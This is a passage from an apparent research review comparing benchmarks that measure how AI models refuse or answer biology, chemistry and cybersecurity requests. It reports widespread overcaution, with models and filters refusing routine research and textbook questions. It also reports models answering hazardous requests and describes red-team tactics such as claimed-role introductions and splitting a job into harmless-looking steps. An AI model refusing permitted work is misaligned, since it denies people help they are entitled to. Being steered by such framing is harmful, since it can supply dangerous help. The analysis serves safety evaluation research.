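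Xue and colleagues kept the harmful training examples and changed the harmless ones. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each harmful request, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then trained a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed, using 248 of these matched requests as the harmless examples in place of about 22,000 general instructions.

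When trained with the general instructions, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems and 99% of database questions. With the matched requests, it refused 1% and 5%. Xue and colleagues attribute such refusals to the model learning to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests too, such as "Can you help me". With the matched requests, however, the model also answered more of the harmful requests on one test, 8% compared with 1.4%.

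The model refused general questions much more often when the harmless examples were less similar to the harmful ones. With closely matched examples, it refused 21% of questions from a set of general conversations. Refusals rose to 55% when Xue and colleagues reworded the harmless examples to be less similar, and to 60% with a looser rewording. Across these changes, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 8% to about 4%. These figures are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

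In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which language models wrote across 44 categories of risk. They added 1,300 of these to 12,000 general training examples. On an independent test of harmless requests, Llama 3 8B gave a full or safe partial answer to 65%, up from 45%. Its scores on four tests with harmful requests stayed the same or rose by about a percentage point. On Zhang and colleagues' own test, the share answered rose from 57% to 99%, but they built that test by the same method as the training examples.

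It is hard to say how much of this came from the new requests, because the model also learned a great deal from the new responses' explanations of which uses would be safe and which would not. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on general reasoning examples alone, it handled only 17% of harmful requests safely on one test. Adding 1,300 examples from their reasoning set raised this to 100%, although the requests in those examples were meant to be harmless.

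These experiments provide strong evidence that training data can cause wrongful refusals in small models, but weaker evidence that it can cause missed hazards. None of them added or removed requests written by specialists, or measured the effect on hazardous requests in specialist language. Harmful answers also increased in Xue and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that harmless examples can reduce wrongful refusals but increase missed hazards.

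### Rival explanations for commercial models

Leading laboratories do not publish their refusal data, so the link between missing expert examples and either error in their models is an inference from small open models and from tests of finished products. At least three other causes could produce some of the same behaviour.

A company might refuse a subject on purpose. Yuan and colleagues note that if a model can only answer or refuse, a company working in dual-use fields must either adopt a rule such as never answering virology requests or risk releasing dangerous information. Refusals under a blanket rule would frustrate virologists, but they would be correct under the company's policy. Matched sets can help distinguish such a policy from a word shortcut, because the policy should produce refusals however someone phrases the question, while the shortcut should produce different results when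 the wording changes.

Provider filters are another possible cause of refusals. In Weidener and colleagues' test of 19 models, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's interface than through others (95% confidence interval about 6 to 78, allowing for similarities between answers from the same model). Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) had the same reason code. Changing the system prompt shifted refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the others. Weidener and colleagues think this pattern fits a system around the model better than case-by-case decisions by the model.

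This explanation doesn't rule out a shortage of expert examples, because a filter is also a trained classifier and could learn the same shortcuts from thin data. Testers can also get misleading results because of how they format prompts. DeLeeuw found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of 75 biology requests with its standard chat formatting, and none without it.

Finally, the purpose of some requests is impossible to know from the text. Zhang and colleagues consider ambiguity a significant reason for wrongful refusals, because many requests have both a safe and an unsafe interpretation. If a vaccine developer and an attacker send the same words with no other context, the model has the same probability of refusing each of them, so its expected discrimination index for that pair is 0. Adding expert examples to the training data can't change this, though a company could check who is asking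 or limit the detail in the answer. However, ambiguity is a poor explanation for refusals of textbook-level questions, which are safe to answer whoever asks.

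## What tests in biology and chemistry show

Tests of finished models show how often models refuse harmless requests, how often they answer dangerous ones, and whether the same models make both errors, but they can't show what caused an error. Three research teams published such tests for biology in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Wintermute and colleagues found that AI agents refused legitimate research more often than tasks with a hidden danger. Marshall and colleagues found that most models almost never refuse a harmless question, while many of them answer dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team asked and what it counted as dangerous.

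### Dangers hidden in laboratory files

For BioSecBench-Refusal, 14 subject-matter experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents (models that can open files and run software). They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. The other 46 are fictional and conceal a biological hazard. In one, a user wants help producing a protein, and the agent can discover that it is toxic only by analysing an attached sequence file.

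Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives the model access to files and tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, which gave it a negative discrimination index. A configuration with the highest refusal rate on both kinds of task would score 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12.

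The experts built much of this contrast into the tasks, although it looks like the double failure that thin training data might produce. They wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning terms, while the routine tasks contain many words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". A system that judges only the wording would do badly almost by design. The negative scores are therefore good evidence that current safeguards depend heavily on wording, but weak evidence about how often a working scientist or an attacker would get the wrong response.

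An agent may also miss a hidden hazard for reasons that have little to do with refusal training. To refuse for the right reason, it has to open the file, analyse a sequence or structure and recognise the danger. An agent with excellent refusal training would still fail if it couldn't do this analysis.

Most of the refusals came from provider filters. For example, the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks. The model itself refused another 4%, which is only about 7% of the tasks that got past the filter. It is unknown how the model would have responded to the tasks the filter blocked.

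Across the 16 configurations, the refusal rates on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think this is because the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. However, a company that is strict about biology in general would refuse more of both kinds, whatever triggered each refusal. Also, half of the configurations run Claude models, so the 16 results are not independent. The gap between the two rates is more persuasive, because it grew as the laboratory safety level of the work rose from 1 to 3, as it would if a filter were reacting to alarming subjects.

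In a second version of the test, the researchers asked the agents whether someone should accept each task, rather than asking them to do it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one harness GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks by its own judgment, up from 4% when it was asked to do the work. More reasoning seems to have increased refusals of both hazardous and routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues call the benefit preliminary, because the filters left few cases in which the agent could decide for itself.

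They also don't claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task. Some of the work is dual-use, and developers can reasonably set different thresholds. But they can say that refusing it sets a stricter standard than the journals that published the original research did.

### Protein-design tasks with different targets

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, makes any danger in a request easy to see. It contains 47 matched sets of three requests, labelled benign, borderline and dual-use according to the target protein. The researchers gave each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

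Kimi K2.6 would rank first by overall refusal rate, even though its index is near zero. A developer could make the same mistake when comparing its own models, as three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus show.

| Model | Benign tasks refused | Dual-use tasks refused | All tasks refused | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
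| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |

Opus 4.7 could not improve on the dual-use tasks, because the earlier versions already refused them all. Going by the majority of the five attempts, it refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. The overall rate alone is therefore not good evidence that Opus 4.7 was the safest.

The benign tasks also provide evidence that the models don't simply refuse because of particular words. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the benign structure-prediction tasks and 83.6% of the benign enzyme-design tasks. All the benign tasks concern ordinary human proteins, so pathogen names can't explain the difference. Before the test, Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight types of task by how directly someone could act on the output. The refusal rates followed that order closely, with a rank correlation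 of 0.976.

Dangerous names weren't always enough to cause a refusal. When the target came from a borderline pathogen, Anthropic's models refused every request in seven of the eight types of task, but only 35% of the requests to write analysis scripts. The models seem to have responded to the kind of work as well as the organism. They may still have been reacting to the vocabulary of design work rather than the work itself, but the researchers did not reword the tasks to check.

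The clearest failures to refuse were on the 15 extra requests with an openly harmful purpose. Seven models refused these every time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%. The other 11 fell short of the 95% standard. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Few sensible policies, if any, would permit those answers. Without results for the same models on everyday crimes, though, it is unclear whether their training left out biology or whether they refuse very few harmful requests on any subject.

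Counting only refusals also misses the many requests that models partly answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16.2% of the dual-use requests in full and another 64.3% in part. Nine of the 18 most advanced models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partly answered at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues did not check whether the partial answers would help an attacker. They also did not have experts judge whether each refusal was warranted.

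### How the label on a toxin task changes the scores

One of the dual-use tasks in RefusalBench is a request for a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, in this case a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Wintermute and colleagues classify a very similar task involving cobra toxin as routine because it resembles antivenom research.

The labels differ because Weidener and colleagues assign the tier by target alone. A toxin goes in the dual-use tier whether the user wants to make it or block it, so the cobra toxin would go there too. If a model refuses both tasks, its refusal is therefore scored as correct on one test and wrongful on the other.

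This choice affects the discrimination index. The table below gives the index under two policies, based on the published rates. The stricter policy, which Weidener and colleagues use for their main results, requires a model to answer the benign tasks and refuse the dual-use ones. The research policy requires it to answer all 141 design tasks and refuse only the 15 openly harmful requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the index under the research policy is 0.960 − 0.078 = 0.88.

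| Model | Index under the stricter policy | Index under the research policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super move from near the bottom to the top between the two columns, although both columns are based on the same answers. Kimi K2.6, which refuses nearly everything, and Llama 3.3 70B, which refuses nearly nothing, do badly under either policy. The figures in the last column are rough because they depend on only 15 harmful requests and count partial answers to the design tasks as answers.

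A company offering a public chatbot might want the stricter policy, and one serving vaccine laboratories might want the less strict one. Either company needs to choose its policy before using these scores to choose a model or decide which training examples to add.

### Direct questions about biology

Marshall and colleagues tested more models and asked them questions directly instead of setting laboratory tasks. BioTIER has 398 questions that a model should refuse when a member of the public asks them and 144 that it should always answer, all written by specialists. Between April and June 2026, the team asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

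DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the questions that models should refuse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. No model with downloadable weights refused more than 47.1%. The models differed much less on the harmless questions, and most answered over 98% of them.

Few models had high rates of both errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed few hazards but refused 23.7% of the harmless questions, which gives it an index of 0.73. OpenAI's GPT-5 has almost the same index, but it refused only 73.4% of the hazardous questions and at most about 2% of the harmless ones. The two models would therefore need opposite corrections. For most of the other models, the main problem is missed hazards.

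That seriously limits any general claim that models refuse textbook questions while answering dangerous ones. In this test, only Anthropic's most heavily protected models often refused harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% of them, and the other heavily protected Claude models refused between 10.6% and 13.7%.

Most of the harmless questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were about risky subjects. Of the 144 harmless questions, 60 covered safe facts about risky subjects and 84 covered other biology. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 and 10 of the 84 in at least seven of ten attempts per question. By the same measure, Opus 4.7 refused 21 and 7.

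Even so, some of these refusals are the kind that worries teachers and students. One group of six questions covers how pathogens evolve, including mutation, natural selection and how to reconstruct a family tree. Much of this is standard teaching material, yet Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six questions and Opus 4.7 refused four.

### A subject that nearly every model missed

Almost every model did poorly on one theme in the highest-risk part of BioTIER. The theme has 12 questions, and Marshall and colleagues withheld its name for safety. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, but still answered half. Questions on this theme made up 42% to 45% of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious models answered.

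A gap in training data could explain this well. If nobody collecting requests for the companies thought of the subject, the training data for all of their models might lack examples of it, and so might the data for their provider filters. But the companies may instead have considered the subject and judged it less dangerous than the specialists did. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while the theme is secret, though a developer with access to the questions could search its own training data for similar ones.

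By contrast, every model refused the same 10 of the 398 questions in at least seven of ten attempts. Seven of these 10 concern a specific pathogen or toxin on an official control list, compared with 44% of all the questions that models should refuse. Models might recognise danger more easily when a request involves a notorious agent, but 10 questions are too few to be confident of this.

### Provider filters in the BioTIER results

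Marshall and colleagues count blocks by provider filters as refusals, so some of their results probably reflect the filters more than refusal training. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous questions, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused 28.1%. The researchers attribute such gaps to the stricter protections (ASL-3) that Anthropic applies to its most capable models.

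In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the hazardous questions, and none of the refusals came from a filter. When it was retested on July 2, it refused 73.5%, and almost all of the refusals came from a filter. Its answers to harmless questions hardly changed, so a filter can reduce the number of hazardous questions a model answers without causing many more refusals of harmless ones, at least on these questions.

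Two other models became less cautious over the same weeks. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. A developer who tests a model through a public service before and after changing its training data could therefore mistake a change in the service for an effect of the new data.

### Results by the apparent skill of the person asking

If refusal training lacks expert-level examples, models should miss more hazards when a request seems to come from an expert. BioTIER has the data to check this. Marshall and colleagues had Google's Gemini models rate each question for the level of skill it suggested, from novice to expert, and then sorted the ratings into low, medium and high.

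But neither the paper nor its supplement reports refusal rates for those three groups. The only published result on skill comes from an analysis of how the models differ. The largest difference, which explains 61% of the variation, is how often a model refuses. The next largest, which explains 10%, is which questions it refuses. The skill ratings were almost uncorrelated with this second difference (r = −0.061, p = 0.156).

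This means that apparent skill doesn't explain why, for example, Anthropic's models refuse different questions from OpenAI's. It doesn't show whether models answer hazardous questions more readily when they sound expert. If every model did, the correlation could still be close to zero, because the models would not differ in this respect. How practical a question was did correlate with the differences between models (r = 0.360). Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

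Someone with access to the existing answers could easily run the missing analysis by comparing refusal rates across skill levels for the 249 highest-risk questions. If the questions divided evenly into three groups of 83, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 15 percentage points for a single model. A large effect would be detectable, and combining models could reveal a smaller one. The comparison should also account for subject, since a theme that experts ask about more often might be easier or harder to recognise as dangerous.

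### Harmless questions and harmless laboratory work

The three biology tests all show that models vary widely and that a high refusal rate does not prove good judgment, but their results differ on how common wrongful refusals are. Ten models took both the protein-design test and BioTIER, so their refusal rates on the requests that each team considered harmless can be compared.

| Model | Benign protein-design tasks refused (Weidener and colleagues) | Harmless biology questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) |
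|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | About 11–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | About 11–14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | About 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | About 2–5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | About 2% or less |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | About 2% or less |

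GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of the harmless questions in BioTIER, which are generally short and conceptual. Wrongful refusals were more common in the other two tests, which set expert-framed work. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign design tasks, and either the filter or the model refused 44% of the routine tasks set by Wintermute and colleagues.

This differs from the simplest prediction about thin training data, which is that models will fail to refuse harmful requests written in specialist language. It could be explained by a model or filter having learned to treat biological design itself as dangerous. If so, adding harmless expert-framed examples might help more than adding textbook questions.

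The comparison has weaknesses, as the results for Kimi K2.6 show. It refused 95.3% of the dual-use design tasks but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous questions. A difference that large could come partly from the system prompt, the grading or how the researchers accessed the model. Weidener and colleagues accessed many of their models through intermediary services and told every model to act as a computational biology assistant. Running both sets of requests under the same conditions would show how much of the gap comes from the requests.

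Researchers also run into these differences in ordinary work. Weidener and colleagues say that, before their study, they had seen one company's model answer a routine request and another company's model refuse it in the same week. They also describe an earlier test by Cai and colleagues of agents using protein-design software, in which three of six leading models refused every task. These cases show that the problem exists outside refusal benchmarks, but not how common it is, because people are more likely to report a refusal than an ordinary answer.

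A refusal can be more disruptive in this kind of work than in a conversation, because it can stop a whole sequence of steps. If an agent has a 10% chance of refusing at each of five steps, and the chances are independent, it will finish about 59% of projects (0.9⁵). In practice the chances are probably not independent, since whatever triggers a refusal at one step may still be there at the next.

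### Chemistry

The evidence for chemistry is older and less complete. SoSBench, which Jiang and colleagues built from official lists of hazards, has 500 chemistry requests. They started from substances with the highest ratings for flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard, so the chemistry part is mostly about explosives and provides little evidence about toxic chemicals.

The researchers tested 26 models and used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer broke a safety policy. The table shows how often answers from six of the models broke the policy in three of the benchmark's fields.

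| Model | Chemistry | Biology | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 10.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.8% | 14.6% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 37.4% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 63.8% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 96.4% |

GPT-4.1's results are some of the best evidence that safety on generic requests may not carry over to technical ones. Jiang and colleagues say that models like it can have harmful-answer rates as low as zero on the generic requests in AdvBench, but GPT-4.1 broke the policy on 50.3% of SoSBench overall. However, different judges produced the two scores, and the researchers made SoSBench harder by discarding requests that failed to draw harmful answers from weaker models. A cleaner test would give a model the same request twice, once with a substance's common name and once with its formula.

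Missing topics don't easily explain why models do worse in pharmacology. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier benchmarks covered it less, but many of the pharmacology requests concern making illegal drugs, which the crowdworkers who built Anthropic's 2022 dataset also asked about. Covering a subject may not be enough if the examples name drugs only in everyday language. Companies may also have given explosives higher priority.

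Specialised models were no safer. ChemDFM, a small model trained for chemistry, broke the policy on 45.4% of the chemistry requests. Jiang and colleagues think that further training on scientific text can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and that developers then do too little to restore it. A laboratory that adapts an open model to its own field should therefore test the model's refusals again.

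The Chinese organisation Concordia AI ran the SoSBench chemistry requests on a wider range of models for its monitoring report on the third quarter of 2025. According to its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 30% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 25% refused fewer than 40%. Refusal rates had hardly improved in a year. Results were worse for biology, where only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

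None of these SoSBench results covers a model released in 2026. They also measure only how often models answer hazardous requests. Without harmless chemistry requests for comparison, nobody can calculate a discrimination index or tell whether a model with a low violation rate distinguishes hazardous requests from harmless ones or refuses chemistry requests in general.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test from the data company Scale AI, has a public set of 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. It covers weapons, political violence and crime. Experienced red-teamers wrote the harmful requests after trying attacks on several leading models.

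For each harmful request, specialists wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response would help someone do harm. A panel of three language models answers these questions for each response. A response that gets a yes on three of five questions scores 60, and a model's risk score is the average over all its responses. This is more informative than counting refusals, because a response that appears to comply but contains nothing useful gets a low score.

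Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.1 and refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66.3 and refused 1.4%. Between these two models, lower risk came with more refusals of harmless requests, a trade-off that Marshall and colleagues later found in biology too. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7, close to Claude's, and refused only 5.2% of the harmless requests.

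The harmless requests are easier than the ones a working chemist would make. They often ask for history or general education, and each differs from its paired harmful request in task and wording as well as hazard. A model could answer all of them and still refuse a legitimate question about a reaction. The harmful requests are attacks designed to get around safeguards, so they too may not resemble what an expert would ordinarily ask.

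Scale AI continues to test newer models with a larger set of about 1,010 harmful requests. By September 2026, its *Fortress* leaderboard listed risk scores of 20.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning and 20.2 for Meta's Muse Spark. The lowest score on the list was 8.2.

These scores combine all the subjects, so we can learn very little from them about chemistry. Only 37 of the 500 public requests that Knight and colleagues released concern chemical weapons. If the private requests have a similar mix, a model could give the most harmful possible answer to every chemistry request and still be at the top of the leaderboard, as long as it answered everything else safely. Its risk score would be about 7.4 (37 / 500 = 7.4%).

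## What tests in cybersecurity show

If a shortage of specialist examples were the main cause of refusal errors, models should make fewer errors in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. Security engineers outnumber virologists and can publish more freely, and they routinely share descriptions of software flaws along with code that demonstrates them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's crowdworkers sent no requests for harmful code in 2022, but developers can now find many.

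Refusal is also harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do many of the same things, such as scanning a network for weaknesses or testing an attack. Often the difference is that the defender has the owner's permission, which is in a contract the model has no access to. Danger can also build up over a long session in which an agent finds a flaw, confirms it and then uses it, even if no single step looks alarming.

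### Early tests of wrongful refusals

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a set of requests that look malicious but are benign. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. Meta plotted these results against refusals of requests for help with cyberattacks, so readers could see both how often a model refused benign requests and how often it complied with harmful ones.

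*PurpCode* (2025), a study of training for safer code generation, used Meta's 750 borderline requests to compare training methods. The starting model scored 90.1, where a higher score means fewer refusals. An existing method, SafeCoder, lowered the score to 26.3, while PurpCode's reinforcement learning raised it to 97.9. Training can therefore create or remove most of a model's wrongful refusals in this field. But the methods differ in more than their example requests, so the comparison doesn't show that missing examples caused the refusals.

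### Requests from a defence competition

Meta's requests were synthetic, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real ones from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all date from 2024. They refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with Claude refusing the most (19.5%) and Llama the fewest (6.6%). These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer.

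The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. They refused no requests about reading logs.

Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe vocabulary as the dominant predictor of refusal, but their figures limit how much it can explain. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 5% of the requests can have contained such words. That is roughly 120 requests and 37 refusals, so about 250 of the 291 refusals must have come from requests without them.

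Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only attack terms and claims of permission scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as well as requests that used the same words.

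The students were also more likely to get a refusal if they said they had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned a defensive role or a sanctioned event and 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they reran only the refused requests, as their description suggests, some of this drop would be due to chance, because a second attempt could only lower the rate. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make false ones.

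### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Current models behave quite differently. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 430 vulnerable pieces of software. Each model received three separate requests about each one:

- **Analysis:** find and explain a security flaw in the source code.
- **Proof of concept:** make a minimal demonstration that a described flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program.
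- **Exploit:** use the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running commands on the machine.

Proofs of concept vary widely in how dangerous they are. One that causes a crash may leave months of expert work before anyone could mount an attack, while others are practically attacks already. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would leave an attacker less work. Saebo and colleagues counted all the analysis requests and the proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, and all the exploit requests and the proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 as risky. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

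The experts' paired ratings fell on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. An experiment also supports the ratings. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received a working level 4 demonstration, it built a successful exploit for 26 of 27 flaws, up from 15 without the demonstration. At level 3, the number rose only from 14 to 17 of 24.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and every safe proof of concept, so they did not distinguish a harmless crash from a near-complete attack. The other two answered some of these requests but were poor at telling the safe ones from the risky ones.

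| Model | Safe proofs of concept refused | Risky proofs of concept refused | Discrimination index for proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | −0.17 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safe demonstrations more often than the risky ones, possibly because the two groups involve different kinds of flaw. Low-rated demonstrations often crash a program by corrupting its memory, while many of the highest-rated ones send a command to a web application. A safeguard that reacted more strongly to memory corruption would produce this result, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

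The overall index hides this failure. A rule that answers all analysis requests and refuses everything else would score 430 / 587 = 0.73 without judging how dangerous any demonstration is. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the ten models, 0.72, because it followed this pattern almost exactly and refused only five analysis requests.

OpenAI may want its models to refuse all proofs of concept. Under that rule, GPT-6 Astra's index would rise to 0.99. Claude Opus 5.5's index would rise only from 0.38 to 0.51, because it also refused nearly half of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. It answered about 221 of them, or 37.6% of all the safe requests.

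By contrast, none of the three open-weight models refused more than ten of the 1,290 requests, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically. A user's choice of model affects whether they get an exploit far more than how they phrase the request.

These results show very little about refusal training, because provider filters and automatic switches to a weaker model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The models themselves refused only 28 times. Campbell and colleagues instead looked for refusals in the text of the 2024 models' answers.

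Filters can also distort tests of skill. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, a filter block or a refusal ends the attempt, which usually counts as a failure on one set of hacking challenges. A low success rate may therefore reflect blocked attempts rather than a lack of skill.

### Claimed purposes and long sessions

Saebo and colleagues tested whether a professional explanation changes the response by adding one of four introductions to the requests for 50 of the tasks. The user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a member of the product's security team, a penetration tester (someone hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) or a researcher running a benchmark.

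Two models made opposite errors after the student's introduction. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 27 of the 73 safe requests, down from 39, and still refused all the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 16 of the 77 risky requests, down from 42, and answered as many of the safe ones as before. The other introductions moved each of these two models in the same direction as the student's did, but by less. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek hardly changed.

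GPT-5.6 Terra's result is the clearest evidence in cybersecurity that a plausible working context can lead a model to miss more hazards. But introducing the user as a student had a larger effect than introducing them as a penetration tester, so sounding like an expert was not the main factor. The researchers made only one attempt at each task, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

The researchers also tested whether danger builds up unnoticed over successive requests. GPT-5.6 Terra normally started each request with no memory of the previous one. When it worked through analysis, proof of concept and exploit in one session, its refusals fell only from 44 to 41. Its success rate on risky requests rose by 6 percentage points because it could reuse earlier work. The long session improved the model's performance more than it weakened the safeguards, but this was a single run with one model.

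A refusal can also come too late. Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing. In 12 cases, it or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working demonstration or exploit in the workspace by the time it refused. Counting these cases as refusals misses the hazard. Of the newer GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 came immediately.

### A framework based on what the request would do

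Good refusals depend on a clear policy for dual-use requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write one. Most of the team works at Irregular, an AI security company. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests, then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different responses. They refined the ratings until they found no more obvious counterexamples, and ended up with five dimensions for rating requests.

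The table applies them to a harmless request from the paper. A user asks a model to review a configuration file for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user wants the model to add protections against forged records and emails if they would not slow the system much, and otherwise to report on the trade-offs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
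|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would contain | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
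| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite uncommon |

A company can then turn the ratings into rules. Two of the paper's three example policies would answer the DNS request. The strictest, which allows only requests with low offensive risk, would refuse it. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that a policy this strict would block many useful defensive requests, and they don't recommend any of the three.

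They reject rules based on topic because requests on the same topic can differ greatly in danger. For example, one user asks how to make a program start automatically on Windows, and another asks how to do the same on a particular network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. But the Windows request is common in ordinary administration and needs little skill, while the device request is rarer, needs an expert and targets equipment on which intrusions are harder to detect. The experts rated the offensive risk as low for Windows and medium for the device.

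Stated intent is unreliable because an attacker can lie about it. Linder and colleagues sent three leading models two requests to collect files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the audit logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. The models missed a serious hazard, but this is only a single example, like OpenAI's pyrotechnics pair.

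The framework is a reasonable guide for experts who label training examples, but its benefits are still unproven. Linder and colleagues did not use it to train a model or a filter, or measure whether it reduces either error. Experts assigned the ratings by hand, and the paper offers no automatic method. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about offensive contribution, without giving a figure, and call the ratings of legitimate frequency highly subjective.

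The framework also rates one request at a time, so an attacker could split a job into steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite as an example GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The ratings also don't depend on who is asking, so a penetration tester with a contract and an intruder would get the same rating for the same request.

### Complaints from security professionals

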